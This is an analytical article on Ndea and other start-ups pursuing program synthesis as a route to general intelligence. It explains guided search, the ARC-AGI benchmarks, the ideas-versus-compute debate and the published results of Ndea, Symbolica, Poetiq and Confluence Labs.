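# Ndea and other ventures betting on program synthesis as the route to general intelligence

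## Program synthesis and the dispute over ideas and compute

François Chollet, who wrote the deep-learning library Keras, and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the automation company Zapier, announced the artificial intelligence laboratory Ndea in January 2025. Y Combinator, a start-up investor that backs the laboratory, lists a team of 15 in its profile *Ndea*. The laboratory's first goal is to merge deep learning, the method behind today's language models, with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that fits some data. The founders hope this will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can learn any skill a person can, about as efficiently. At the launch, Chollet spoke of "a small but real chance" of a breakthrough, as The Decoder reported in *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*. The bet rests on the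 claim that the field of AI lacks some basic idea and that running present methods on larger computers will not make up for it.

### How program synthesis works

Program synthesis means automatically finding a program that meets a specification. In this line of work the specification is usually a few examples, each pairing an input with its correct output. Take a puzzle on three-by-three grids, where R is a red cell, B a blue cell and a dot an empty one:

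```
             Input      Output

Example 1    R . .      . . .
             . . .      . . .
             . . B      B . R

Example 2    R B .      . . .
             . . .      . . R
             . . .      . . B

Test         . . R
             B B .        ?
             . . .
```

The solver must work out the rule from the two examples and apply it to the test grid. A synthesis system looks for the rule in a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language whose basic operations suit one kind of problem. Five operations are enough here:

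- `mirror` exchanges left and right
- `flip` exchanges top and bottom
- `turn` rotates the grid a quarter turn clockwise
- `drop` lets every coloured cell fall as far down its column as it can
- `swap` makes red cells blue and blue cells red

The crudest search tries every program, shortest first. None of the five one-step programs reproduces Example 1. Five of the 25 two-step programs do, and they come down to three rules: `mirror` and `drop` in either order, `swap` and `drop` in either order, and `turn` followed by `drop`. Example 2 rules out everything except `turn` followed by `drop`. On the test grid, that program leaves two blue cells stacked in the middle column and a red one in the bottom right corner:

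```
. . .
. B .
. B R
```

Two examples were enough, and the program would work unchanged on a grid a hundred cells wide. The problem is the number of candidate programs, because five operations already allow almost ten million programs of ten steps, and a DSL for real puzzles needs far more operations. *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) calls this combinatorial explosion the key challenge of the method.

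Their answer to this is guided search, in which a trained neural network uses the examples to rank the candidate programs and the search tries the likeliest first. In both outputs above, every coloured cell lies on the floor of the grid or on top of another coloured cell. A network trained on such puzzles could learn to rank `drop` first for the last step, which would leave five two-step programs to check instead of 25. The saving grows with program length. If a network cut the choice at each step from five operations to two, the search would have 1,024 ten-step programs to check instead of ten million. A bad ranking slows the search, but the search still checks each candidate against the examples and rejects any program that fails. Chollet compares guided search to chess, where a player uses intuition to choose which few lines of play to calculate.

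The idea of combining neural networks with symbolic search predates Ndea. Microsoft Research's *Neural-Guided Deductive Search* describes a 2018 system that adds a neural component to a symbolic search procedure. Networks that write programs unaided need a lot of training data and don't guarantee a correct result, and the researchers wanted to avoid both problems.

An engineer could instead give the same puzzle to an ordinary neural network, which is a long formula with thousands or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training feeds the network an input, measures how far its output is from the right one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. This method, called gradient descent, doesn't need a list of candidate programs, so it avoids the combinatorial explosion, but it does need a lot of data. Countless settings of the weights would reproduce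 both examples but disagree about the test grid, and usually only many more examples will narrow them down. Knoop and Chollet say that gradient descent needs a dense sample of the problem, while program search can work with very few examples but may never get through all the possibilities.

Program synthesis in this sense also differs from what a coding assistant does. A programmer tells the assistant in words what the software should do, and a language model writes code that people or tests then judge. For Ndea, the program is what the system learns, a model of the data that serves the same role as a neural network's weights. The two approaches can overlap. Knoop and Chollet recount how Ryan Greenblatt, an independent entrant, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each grid puzzle and then ran them all against the puzzle's examples. This was program synthesis with a language model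 generating the candidates and a general programming language in place of a DSL. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of programs doubled.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence and the ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's preference for learning from few examples goes back to his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. The definition uses the range of tasks considered (scope), what the system knows before it starts (priors), what it sees while learning (experience), and how far the situations it must handle are from those it has met (generalisation difficulty). Roughly, the formula divides generalisation difficulty by the sum of priors and experience, then averages the result over the tasks in scope. If two systems end up equally good at a new game, the one that needed less practice and less built-in knowledge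 is more intelligent.

Intelligence is defined this way because skill alone can be misleading. With unlimited training data or enough hand-coded knowledge, a developer can get a system to any level of performance at a fixed task without making it any better at learning the next one. Knoop and Chollet liken skill to a road network and intelligence to a company that builds roads.

Not everyone accepts that intelligence is only efficient learning. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) grants that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it captures everything people ordinarily mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's approach may be so closely tied to one class of abstract puzzle that it measures aptitude for those puzzles. This second objection seems to me easy to answer in theory, because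 the definition covers any range of tasks. It seems hard to answer in practice, because the evidence people cite for the definition comes almost entirely from Chollet's own series of tests.

That series is ARC-AGI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. The first version appeared with the 2019 paper and contains 1,000 puzzles of the kind shown above. Each gives a few pairs of grids, up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and the solver must produce the output for a new input. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) notes that the solver has two attempts and earns nothing for a grid that is nearly right. The puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the notion of an object, counting and simple geometry. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format, but its puzzles require several steps of reasoning that depend on one another, or have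 rules that change with context. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people spend about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the first version and about 300 on one from the second.

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in full in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. *Schema* (2026) counts 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for evaluations that the organisers run, and 55 private ones for competitions.

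The score compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with a human baseline for first-time play. Later levels count more, and the penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets about a quarter of the credit for that level. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can reason for as long as it likes or call other software between moves without lowering its score. ARC-AGI-3 therefore rewards efficient use of experience, in keeping with the 2019 definition, but an agent can still score highly with enormous spending on computation.

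### Insight-limited or compute-limited

AI progress is insight-limited if a missing idea would speed it up more than a large increase in computing power would, and compute-limited if more computing power would speed it up more than any idea researchers are likely to find soon. Either claim could be consistent with almost any evidence unless one specifies a measure of progress, an amount of computing power and a time period.

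Suppose compute increases a hundredfold over two years, and progress is measured by the share of a fresh set of tasks that a system solves. The insight-limited claim is false if existing methods gain more from the extra compute than any new method gains on the old compute budget. The compute-limited claim is false if a new method on the old budget beats existing methods on the larger one. If neither more compute nor new methods help much, both claims are false and something else is the limit, possibly data. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that today's reasoning models can automate a field only where they have enough knowledge of it and an exact way to check their answers, and that both are expensive to provide.

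The dispute also depends on whether success through brute force counts as intelligence. Knoop and Chollet estimated in 2024 that Greenblatt's method would beat the first ARC-AGI if it generated more than 100 million programs per puzzle, and they agreed that a large enough data centre could do this. They denied that the result would be AGI, because their definition of intelligence includes efficiency. Their position is consistent, but it makes their claim that AGI needs a new idea harder to refute, because if results that depend on heavy computation don't count, progress from more computing power can't show that the idea was unnecessary.

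Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the laboratory Safe Superintelligence, predicted in a November 2025 interview that scaling AI models up another hundredfold would make a difference but would not transform what they can do. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) summarises his remarks. The prediction could be proved wrong, but people would first have to agree on what counts as a transformation. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, holds nearly the opposite view. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he says three foundations for AGI are already in place: the transformer (the network design behind language models), large-scale pre-training and reasoning. McGrew denies that a big idea is missing, which is a weaker claim than saying that computing power is the bottleneck. He also expected diminishing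 returns from pre-training.

In mixed cases, a new idea helps much only with more computing power. For example, an old method might score 20 percent on a test with a small computing budget and 25 percent with a budget a hundred times larger, while a new method scores 22 and 60 percent. The new idea adds two points on the small budget and 35 on the large one, and the extra computing power adds five points to the old method's score and 38 to the new one's. Most of the gain from 20 to 60 percent requires both the idea and the computing power, so it makes little sense to ask which was responsible.

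The recent history of AI looks much like this. The transformer was an idea from 2017, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes how it opened an era in which performance kept rising through more data and computation, with no further change of design. Reasoning at the time of use was another idea. The same paper reports that language models without it did poorly on the first ARC-AGI however large they grew. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which had it, did much better, but o1's accuracy also climbed steadily with the computation it used on each answer. The mixed case is awkward for a laboratory of 15 people, since a firm with far more computing power might benefit most from the laboratory's discoveries.

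### Knoop's statement of June 2025

Knoop put the insight-limited claim in its best-known short form on 19 June 2025, when he said on the technology talk show TBPN that "we are idea constrained to get to AGI". TBPN Digest's *Mike Knoop* (2025), a summary of the interview, reports him as saying that AGI is constrained by ideas and not by compute, but the summary added the contrast with compute. In the broadcast, Knoop called for new ideas and major breakthroughs without directly weighing them against computing power. The contrast does fit what he and Chollet had argued the year before, when they asked whether scale was all that AGI needed.

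His main evidence was ARC-AGI. He said that no system could solve ARC-AGI-2 at the time, and that even the specialised entries in that year's public contest were improving more slowly than the 2024 entries had. He added that language models had absorbed most of what humanity has written but had produced hardly any new ideas, whereas a person who knew all of it would surely connect two distant fields at least once. He made an exception for AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that had made real but, in his view, marginal discoveries, for instance in matrix multiplication. He also said that program synthesis, the approach Ndea is betting on, needs much less data than deep learning.

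The argument from ARC-AGI-2 was weak even then. A test that no system can pass shows that something is missing, but not whether that is an idea, more computation or suitable training data. The argument also dated quickly. Vahdati and colleagues record a Google model, Gemini 3 Deep Think, scoring 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2 by February 2026, and Knoop, back on TBPN in March 2026, said the previous November's models had begun to saturate the test. The remark about new ideas has not held up either, since *ARC-AGI-3* cites a novel result in quantum physics that an automated reasoning system found in late 2025.

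None of this proves the opposite claim, because it is unclear what raised the scores. Vahdati and colleagues give much of the credit to methods that test and revise candidate answers while working on a puzzle, which would count as ideas. But they say they cannot separate the effects of better reasoning from those of contaminated data or tuning to the benchmark. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Knoop and Chollet founded, believes that frontier models (the most capable general models of the day) had in effect trained on a dense sample of similar puzzles, by accident or by design. A laboratory can generate millions of such puzzles, which requires computing power more than a new theory of learning.

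## What Ndea has disclosed about its plan

Chollet and Knoop announced Ndea on 15 January 2025, and Knoop left his post as head of AI at Zapier to work on it, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Y Combinator's profile of the company dates its founding to 2024 and lists it in the Winter 2026 batch, so Ndea entered the start-up programme about a year after its public launch. Neither the profile nor Ndea's launch essay gives a funding figure. This matters to the dispute over ideas and compute because outsiders can't tell how much computing power Ndea could buy if its method needed a lot.

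### The launch essay

In the essay, Ndea says its aim is AI "capable of independent invention and discovery". The founders believe faster scientific progress now depends on this alone, and they hope to fit the next hundred years of progress into 50, or perhaps ten. They argue that deep learning can't do this because it is inefficient at learning anything new and only reproduces what its training data contained. They consider these problems fundamental and say incremental improvements won't lead to AGI.

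Neither the criticism about training data nor Knoop's later remark about new ideas has held up well. The criticism of inefficiency has held up better, because a system can make discoveries and still need far more data than a person to learn an unfamiliar skill.

The founders also compare program synthesis in 2025 with deep learning around 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin and most of the field then changed its methods. The comparison implies that program synthesis is immature, which few people would dispute, and that it is about to take off. The founders name no result comparable to AlexNet to support the second claim. Whether one appears within a few years would be a fair test of the comparison.

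Another problem with the analogy is the cost of computing. In a June 2025 talk, Chollet said that falling computing costs had largely driven deep learning's breakthroughs in the 2010s, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3 and his path*. If program synthesis really is where deep learning was in 2012, it may also need cheaper computing to break through. SiliconANGLE pointed out at the launch that program synthesis uses a great deal of computing power, and that Chollet believed he had a way around this, which the essay identifies as guided search.

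Ndea's founders write that every frontier laboratory has begun to explore program synthesis, but that most see it as a small component of AGI, whereas Ndea gives it the same weight as deep learning. In remarks reproduced in *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, Chollet has described OpenAI's o3 as a form of program search guided by deep learning. In his view, o3 searches through possible chains of thought, each a set of instructions in ordinary language, and the underlying language model guides the search. A single ARC-AGI puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) and cost thousands of dollars.

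He contrasts o3's instructions, which a language model has to carry out, with the symbolic programs Ndea wants, which a computer can execute. A language model can make mistakes when following written instructions, while a computer runs a program exactly as written every time. The large laboratories already accept that search helps, and Ndea is making the narrower bet that the search should produce formal code.

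### Staff and open posts

Ndea's hiring is better evidence of what the laboratory works on than its essay, because it has to pay the people it hires. Three of its technical staff, Céline Hocquette, Clément Bonnet and Bryan Landers, appear by name in the company's podcast, *Abstract Synthesis*, which Landers hosts. Hocquette's background is in inductive logic programming, a branch of AI in which a system learns logical rules from examples and background facts. She did her doctorate at Imperial College London under Stephen Muggleton, a leading figure in that field, and then worked at Oxford with Andrew Cropper.

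One of her papers with Cropper, from 2024, shows what a specialist in logic might contribute. Most synthesis systems look for a chain of operations that turns the whole input into the whole output. Hocquette and Cropper instead break each example into small facts, such as "the input has a red cell in row 1, column 1". For a three-by-three grid, the operation `mirror` then becomes one short rule: an output cell in column *c* has the colour of the input cell in the same row and column 4 − *c*. The system can learn that rule from individual cells, without having to find a long chain of operations. The two researchers tested the approach on text strings, lists and ARC-style puzzles. The paper predates Ndea's launch, so it is evidence of the laboratory's expertise but not of its results.

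A year after its launch, Ndea was still recruiting for both halves of its original plan. In February 2026, Hocquette advertised one post in deep learning that guides search and another in symbolic reasoning (*Research Positions in Program Synthesis at Ndea*). She described the goal as combining logic-based reasoning with guided search, named ARC as a benchmark the team works on, and gave automated scientific discovery as the long-term aim. According to its *Technical Staff* listing, Ndea offers $175,000 to $250,000 a year plus 0.10 to 0.20 percent of the company for the search post, and asks for experience in deep learning and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward.

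### A library that grows with use

Chollet gave his most detailed public outline of the design in a talk to start-up founders in San Francisco on 16 June 2025, which Y Combinator released the following month (*François Chollet*, 2025). He began with two kinds of abstraction. The first is comparing things by measurable features, such as recognising that two photographs both show dogs, which deep learning does well. The second is comparing structures, which means recognising that two procedures are the same even though they work on different material. A programmer does this on seeing that sorting names and sorting prices need the same code. Chollet thinks that intelligence requires both.

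The proposed system would work in a cycle:

1. Neural networks extract reusable abstractions from very large datasets.
2. A shared library stores them.
3. When a new problem arrives, a network suggests promising candidates, and a symbolic search assembles pieces from the library into a program for that problem.
4. If the solution contains a new piece that could be useful elsewhere, the system adds it to the library.

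The fourth step can shorten later searches, as the grid operations from the earlier puzzle show. Running `turn` and then `drop` is like tipping a box of loose blocks onto its side. Suppose the system has solved several puzzles with this pair and stores it as a sixth operation, `tip`. The next puzzle requires tipping the box twice. With the original five operations, the answer is `turn`, `drop`, `turn`, `drop`, which is one of 625 possible four-step programs. With `tip` in the library, the answer is `tip`, `tip`, which is one of only 36 two-step programs.

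Experience can also make the search longer. On a puzzle that needs ten steps and has no use for `tip`, the extra operation raises the number of possible ten-step programs from almost ten million to about 60 million. A library that kept everything would soon make the search too long, so the system must choose which abstractions to keep, and the network that ranks the candidates must adapt as the library grows. The outline reported by The Decoder does not specify how the system would choose abstractions.

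The design also assumes that new problems mostly reuse old parts. Chollet's "kaleidoscope hypothesis", as summarised by getAbstract, holds that the world looks endlessly new but recombines a small set of abstractions. The assumption is reasonable for ARC-AGI, whose puzzles draw only on core knowledge. It is less obviously true of scientific invention, Ndea's stated goal, which may require a concept that nobody has yet formed. The fourth step would have to supply such concepts, and Ndea has disclosed less about that step than about the others.

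Ndea's system might need only three examples of a new puzzle, but in the first step of the plan it would already have built its library from massive datasets. A comparison with language models would have to count that earlier data as well. Chollet's own definition of intelligence requires this, because it counts a system's existing knowledge against it.

Library learning is also older than Ndea. DreamCoder, a system by Kevin Ellis and colleagues, combined it with neural guidance several years earlier. Ndea wrote on X in April 2026 that Ellis was the podcast's most-requested guest. Ndea's contribution would have to be a version of library learning that works on a much larger scale.

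### Symbolic descent

By March 2026 Chollet was describing the project in broader terms on Y Combinator's Lightcone podcast, in the episode *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026). In an extract that Ndea posted on X, he calls the work "an alternative to Deep Learning itself" and names the method symbolic descent. According to Summify's *François Chollet*, an automated summary of the episode, Ndea wants to find the shortest symbolic model that explains the data, whereas deep learning fits weights to data. This follows minimum description length, the principle of preferring the model that minimizes the total number of bits needed to encode both the model and the data with its help. Chollet expects such models to need less training data, run more efficiently and cope better with new situations.

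Gradient descent can't find these models because it depends on small changes, and a program can't change by a small amount. There is no program one hundredth of the way from `mirror` to `turn`, and replacing one operation with the other may fix the output completely or ruin it. Symbolic descent would need another way to choose which change to a partly correct program to try next.

Ndea hasn't published the details of symbolic descent, so nobody outside the laboratory can say what a single step consists of, how the method measures progress or how it escapes dead ends. The name may refer to a new algorithm, or it may be a new label for guided search in which a neural network proposes the changes. The second reading fits the laboratory's other statements better. In February 2026 it was hiring deep learning specialists to guide search, and in June its profile on X still read "Deep Learning-guided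 Program Synthesis".

The plan's scope has clearly grown. In January 2025 the founders called deep learning and program synthesis equally important and proposed to merge them. The new aim, an alternative to deep learning, would also require handling what deep learning does well, such as photographs and speech. A program that models photographs would be vastly longer than a rule for a coloured grid, which makes the problem of combinatorial explosion worse. Ndea has shown no evidence that it has solved this problem even for short programs.

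### One paper with an Ndea author

As of December 2026, there appears to be one public research paper that lists an author at Ndea, and no public system or benchmark score from the company itself. In that paper, *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026) present the Neural Language Interpreter (NLI), a neural network that invents its own small programming language to create the halfway programs that ordinary code lacks. They presented the paper at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, according to ML Anthology's *Bonnet, Clément*.

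NLI has two parts. The first reads a few input-output examples and writes a program as a sequence of code numbers. The second executes the program on a new input, one code number at a time. The network learns what each number means during training, when it is given all but one of the examples for a task and has to predict the output of the one left out. A penalty on using many different numbers encourages it to reuse them. When it learned to shift a sequence to the left, it came to use 231 for a shift of one place and 476 for a shift of two.

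Each position in a halfway program can hold a blend of operations, say 70 percent of one and 30 percent of another. The output changes smoothly as the blend changes, so gradient descent works again. Given a new task, NLI makes a first guess, then adjusts the blends from several starting points at once to fit the examples better. It gradually pushes each blend towards a single operation.

Macfarlane and colleagues tested whether NLI could solve tasks outside the range of its training. Its rivals included in-context learning, where a network reads the examples and answers directly, and test-time training, where it adjusts its weights on the examples of the very task it is about to solve. The figures are the share of correct answers on the unfamiliar tasks:

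| Training tasks | Test tasks | Best rival | NLI's first guess | NLI with gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts of 1 to 5 places | Shifts of 6 to 10 places | 3% | 0% | 99% |
| Shifts of 7 to 9 places | Shifts of 1 to 3 places | about 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Single operations | Operations in combination | 29% | 17% | 91% |

To shift by eight places, which it had never seen done, NLI combined four single shifts with two double ones. Without search, it did no better than its rivals. Its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks also depended on the form of the program, falling from 97 percent to between 1 and 5 percent when the researchers removed the step-by-step execution or the separate code numbers. These results support a central part of Ndea's case, that reusable pieces and a search at the time of use can let a system go beyond its training data.

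They support it on very small problems, with test sequences of 20 items. NLI's language has no "if" and can't express an operation with a variable setting, such as "add *k*" for any *k*. On DeepCoder, a harder benchmark of short programs that manipulate lists of numbers, NLI roughly matched ExeDec, an established system that, unlike NLI, was trained on the correct programs. An earlier design by Macfarlane and Bonnet, which compresses a whole program into one block of numbers, did better than NLI when the test changed the order of familiar concepts or introduced new operations.

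The training also required a lot of data. For the shift and combination tests, it ran for 100,000 batches of 512 tasks, or about 51 million tasks with repeats. NLI needs few examples of a new task only after it has trained on an enormous number of related ones. Accuracy in the combination test also rose with the amount of computation used for the search, and Macfarlane and colleagues name the computation this search requires as a primary bottleneck. At the launch, Chollet believed he could get around the heavy computation that program synthesis requires, but the method in this paper still needs it.

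NLI is only loosely connected to Ndea. Bonnet is the only one of the four authors at the company, and the others work at universities in Amsterdam and Alberta. The researchers acknowledge funding from Canadian and Dutch research programmes and computing power from Google and the cloud company Modal. They thank Chollet only for some early conversations about programs that can repeat steps and handle longer inputs. NLI also relies on gradient descent throughout, including for the search, although symbolic descent is meant to replace that method. Its vocabulary stays fixed after training, so it doesn't include the growing library.

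The rest of Ndea's public output is mostly a podcast about published program synthesis papers, nearly all by people outside the company. Its posts on X between January and June 2026 advertise episodes and jobs. One job advertisement refers to "the most advanced program synthesis system" but gives no result that could be used to compare it with others.

### Chollet's estimate of success

In their launch essay, the founders called their chances of success "low, but not zero". Chollet also spoke at the time of a "small but real chance" of creating AI that learns at least as efficiently as people and keeps improving "with no bottlenecks in sight", as The Decoder quoted him. Ndea could fall far short of that ambitious goal and still produce a useful method.

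In March 2026, according to Summify, Chollet put the chance of success at around 10 to 15 percent. This is weaker evidence than a direct quotation because it comes from an automated summary that misspells Ndea as "NDIA" and doesn't define success or set a date for it. The estimate is at least plausible given what the founders said at the launch.

The same summary reports that Chollet expects AGI by about 2030. If both figures are right, he thinks AGI will probably arrive within a few years and Ndea probably won't build it. Another laboratory might build it with program synthesis, or the large laboratories might build it with descendants of today's models. Chollet seems to allow for the second possibility, because in the summary he says that scaling is producing results but isn't optimal. That is a much milder claim than the one in the launch essay, where the founders ruled out reaching AGI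 through incremental improvements. If present methods can reach AGI inefficiently, more computing power might get them there sooner, and the missing idea would reduce the resources needed for AGI without being necessary for it.

Chollet also guessed that the code for AGI might run to fewer than 10,000 lines, working on a large knowledge base. The guess fits his view that intelligence rests on a few principles, but it offers only limited support for program synthesis, because the code that defines and trains a language model can also be short. Nearly everything a language model knows is in its weights, and most of what Chollet's system knows would similarly be in its knowledge base. His guess doesn't cover how much computation it would take to fill that knowledge base or to discover the 10,000 lines.

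Founders who need to attract staff and investors have a reason to call the dominant method fundamentally flawed, so their criticism of deep learning needs independent support. They have less reason to volunteer that they will probably fail, so the low odds they give are more likely to be sincere, though not necessarily accurate.

Ndea's silence about results, after almost two years, is weak evidence against it. The company may have nothing promising to publish, but a small company may also keep a promising method secret. Suppose, for illustration, that labs on course to succeed would stay silent this long 50 percent of the time, and labs headed for failure 90 percent of the time. A 12 percent chance of success would then drop to about 7 percent. Even outright failure would be only weak evidence on whether AI lacks a basic idea, because Chollet put the chance of failure at 85 percent or more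 while believing that the idea was there to be found.

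## Other ventures that build on program synthesis

Several other organisations treat program synthesis as a route to more capable AI, though they mean different things by the term. Most have published more results than Ndea. Symbolica, like Ndea, wants to develop a new way of learning. Poetiq and Confluence Labs have existing language models write programs, run them and correct them. Basis Research Institute, a non-profit, works on programs that model how a small world behaves. These differences in approach affect how much each result can prove, because a company that uses a large laboratory's language model also benefits from the computing power that trained it.

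Agemo, which Chollet and Knoop advise, also talks about synthesis, but its *Building AI reasoning systems for software* describes making software from natural-language instructions. A system that does this is closer to a coding assistant than to a system that learns a rule from examples.

### Earlier ventures

Gamalon, which Ben Vigoda founded in 2013, promoted a method it called Bayesian program synthesis. Its software wrote and rewrote probabilistic programs until one explained the data well. These programs contain random choices, so they can describe how messy data might have arisen. When it launched publicly in 2017, the company said the method needed far fewer examples than deep learning. It later sold software for interpreting and answering customers' messages.

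Dileep George and Scott Phoenix founded Vicarious in 2010 to build human-like AI on principles taken from the brain. According to Astera's *Program Update*, George's work there drew worldwide attention for solving text CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots, with about as little data as a person needs. Vicarious later worked on program synthesis. In a 2019 paper in *Science Robotics*, Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues at the company described a system that inferred short programs from pairs of before-and-after pictures, which robots then carried out on real objects. Vicarious went into industrial robotics, and Alphabet bought it in 2022. George went to DeepMind after the sale, according to a panel biography from the law firm Mintz. He has since joined Astera, which has committed over $1 billion across ten years to its AGI research.

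Both companies ended up selling something much narrower than general intelligence. This is only weak evidence against program synthesis, because neither had a neural network that could suggest whole programs in an ordinary programming language. Their history suggests that start-ups struggle to keep funding basic research without a product.

Other new laboratories are betting on different ideas. AMI Labs is betting on neural world models, and Flapping Airplanes on data-efficient learning. Recursive Superintelligence and Mirendil are both betting on AI that improves itself. Recursive Superintelligence has $650 million, according to GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*, and Mirendil has $200 million, according to Dina's *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (2026).

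### Symbolica

George Morgan, a former Tesla engineer, founded Symbolica in 2022. The mathematician John Baez traces the company to Morgan's worry that deep learning could not "scale to infinity" (*Category Theorists in AI*, 2025). According to one of its job advertisements, Symbolica has raised over $30 million from investors including Khosla Ventures.

Symbolica's stated bet is close to Ndea's. Its paper *Neural + Symbolic* describes a plan for a general-purpose program synthesis engine that is not built on a language model. The company wants to design a new kind of neural network using category theory, the mathematics of how structures relate and combine, and type theory, which sets rules for what kind of data each part of a program accepts and returns. The network would propose a program, run it internally and check the result, and feedback from the check would adjust every part of the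 system.

Types can shorten a search. Suppose the small grid language from the earlier puzzle had another operation, `count`, which returned the number of coloured cells. A search that respected types would never waste time building programs that count the cells and then apply the operation for turning a grid upside down to the resulting number.

Symbolica also wants every program its system generates to be provably correct. Such a proof can show that a program runs without errors or meets a written specification, but not that it captures the rule the puzzle's author had in mind, since several provably correct programs may fit the same examples.

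In 2024 VentureBeat reported that Symbolica's approach promised complex reasoning with far less training data and computing power than current models need. Achieving this would be strong evidence that AI is limited by insight, but Symbolica has not claimed to have done so. Its *Intelligence, Redefined* says several fundamental breakthroughs are still required, and the company acknowledges that it may fail.

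The company's best-known result comes from a different system, an open-source toolkit called Agentica that works with existing language models. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) explains how it solves a grid puzzle:

1. Agentica gives a language model the examples and test inputs in a live Python session, where the model can run code and keep its intermediate results.
2. The model writes a Python function for the rule it suspects and runs it on the examples.
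3. It compares the outputs with the correct grids and uses the mismatches to revise the function.
4. It can start up to nine helpers in each attempt, for instance to study one example or try a rival rule, and gives each only the information it needs.
5. It returns a final function, whose output on the test grid becomes the answer.

A 350-line Python solver using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 85.3 percent on the 120 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, at $6.94 a puzzle. The model alone scored 79.0 percent at $3.81. Most of the score therefore comes from the language model, and a venture now has to build little itself to do program synthesis.

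Symbolica calls Agentica a first step towards its synthesis engine. The toolkit uses types to catch errors, but it contains no new kind of neural network or learning method. Its score therefore isn't evidence for the claim that Symbolica's planned architecture would need less data or computing power.

### Poetiq and Confluence Labs

Shumeet Baluja and Ian Fischer, both formerly at Google DeepMind, founded Poetiq in June 2025. The job site Simplify reports that Poetiq raised $45.8 million in a seed round led by FYRFLY Venture Partners and Surface Ventures. In a statement in Built In's *AI Meta-System Developer Poetiq Raises $45.8M*, Baluja calls language models "impressive databases" and says they aren't the best tools for deep reasoning. To address this, Poetiq adds a layer of software on top of them.

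This software consists of a solver for ARC-AGI puzzles and a "meta-system" that designs such solvers. The solver is a refinement loop. It prompts a language model for a solution, often as code, tests the solution on the examples and returns the errors to the model for another try. It also checks its own progress to determine when an answer is good enough, and TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that it needed fewer than two requests per problem on average. For the meta-system, a customer supplies a few hundred examples of a task, and the system builds and keeps refining a specialised agent for it.

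ARC Prize (2025) verified that Poetiq's solver scored 54 percent on ARC-AGI-2 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at about $30 a puzzle. The solver later reached 75 percent on the public puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at under $8 a puzzle. The Decoder reported that Poetiq hadn't adjusted the solver for the new model. The two scores come from different sets of puzzles, so they are only roughly comparable, but changing the language model seems to have helped a good deal, even though Poetiq considers such models poor at reasoning.

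One observer objected that the solver might work only on ARC-AGI. Poetiq replied that the solver is specialised but the meta-system behind it is general. If so, the ARC-AGI scores measure the solver, which is the less important part of the company's idea. A better test would give the meta-system many unrelated tasks and compare the agents it builds with ones that engineers build by hand in the same time.

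Confluence Labs states its bet on program synthesis most directly. Brent Burdick and Niranjan Baskaran founded the company, which Y Combinator backs, and announced it in February 2026. In their launch post, they describe their approach as program synthesis driven by language models and call learning efficiency the main bottleneck to solving the world's hardest problems. They want to help researchers in fields where data are scarce because experiments are expensive, such as drug design and hardware engineering.

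Confluence Labs reported 97.9 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $11.77 per puzzle. Its solver prompts a language model to write code for the rule in each puzzle, lets it build on its earlier work over many steps and gives it an exact way to measure success. The founders' first principle is to present each puzzle so that it resembles the language model's training data as closely as possible. This is sensible engineering, but it conflicts somewhat with the company's argument, since the system can learn each puzzle from a few examples because the model was trained on an enormous amount of code.

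These systems also bear on Ndea's narrower bet that a search should produce formal code rather than instructions in ordinary language. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists two solvers from September 2025 that differ on this point. Jeremy Berman's had a language model evolve instructions in English, and scored 29.4 percent on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a total cost of $3,648. Eric Pang's evolved Python programs and stored them in a growing library, much as Ndea plans to do, and scored 26.0 percent for $476. The software company Imbue tried both forms in one system, and its *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) reports that rules in English alone gave no significant gain in accuracy and cost far more. Formal code looks cheaper in these cases, but they don't show that it solves more puzzles.

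### Worlds written as programs

Basis Research Institute uses program synthesis to discover how an environment works. Zenna Tavares is its co-founder and president. According to its job listing *Research Scientist, World Models*, Basis was founded in 2022 and has seven employees. Basis compares its goal to the way children explore the world, making predictions and revising their beliefs. It is developing systems that write programs to explain what they observe, and that invent the languages they write those programs in.

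A program of this kind predicts what will happen after each possible action, so an agent can use it to test a plan before acting. Prediction is difficult when a cause is invisible. Suppose clicking a lamp turns it on only if the player has already pressed a certain key, and pressing the key changes nothing on the screen. No rule based only on the visible screen can then predict what a click will do.

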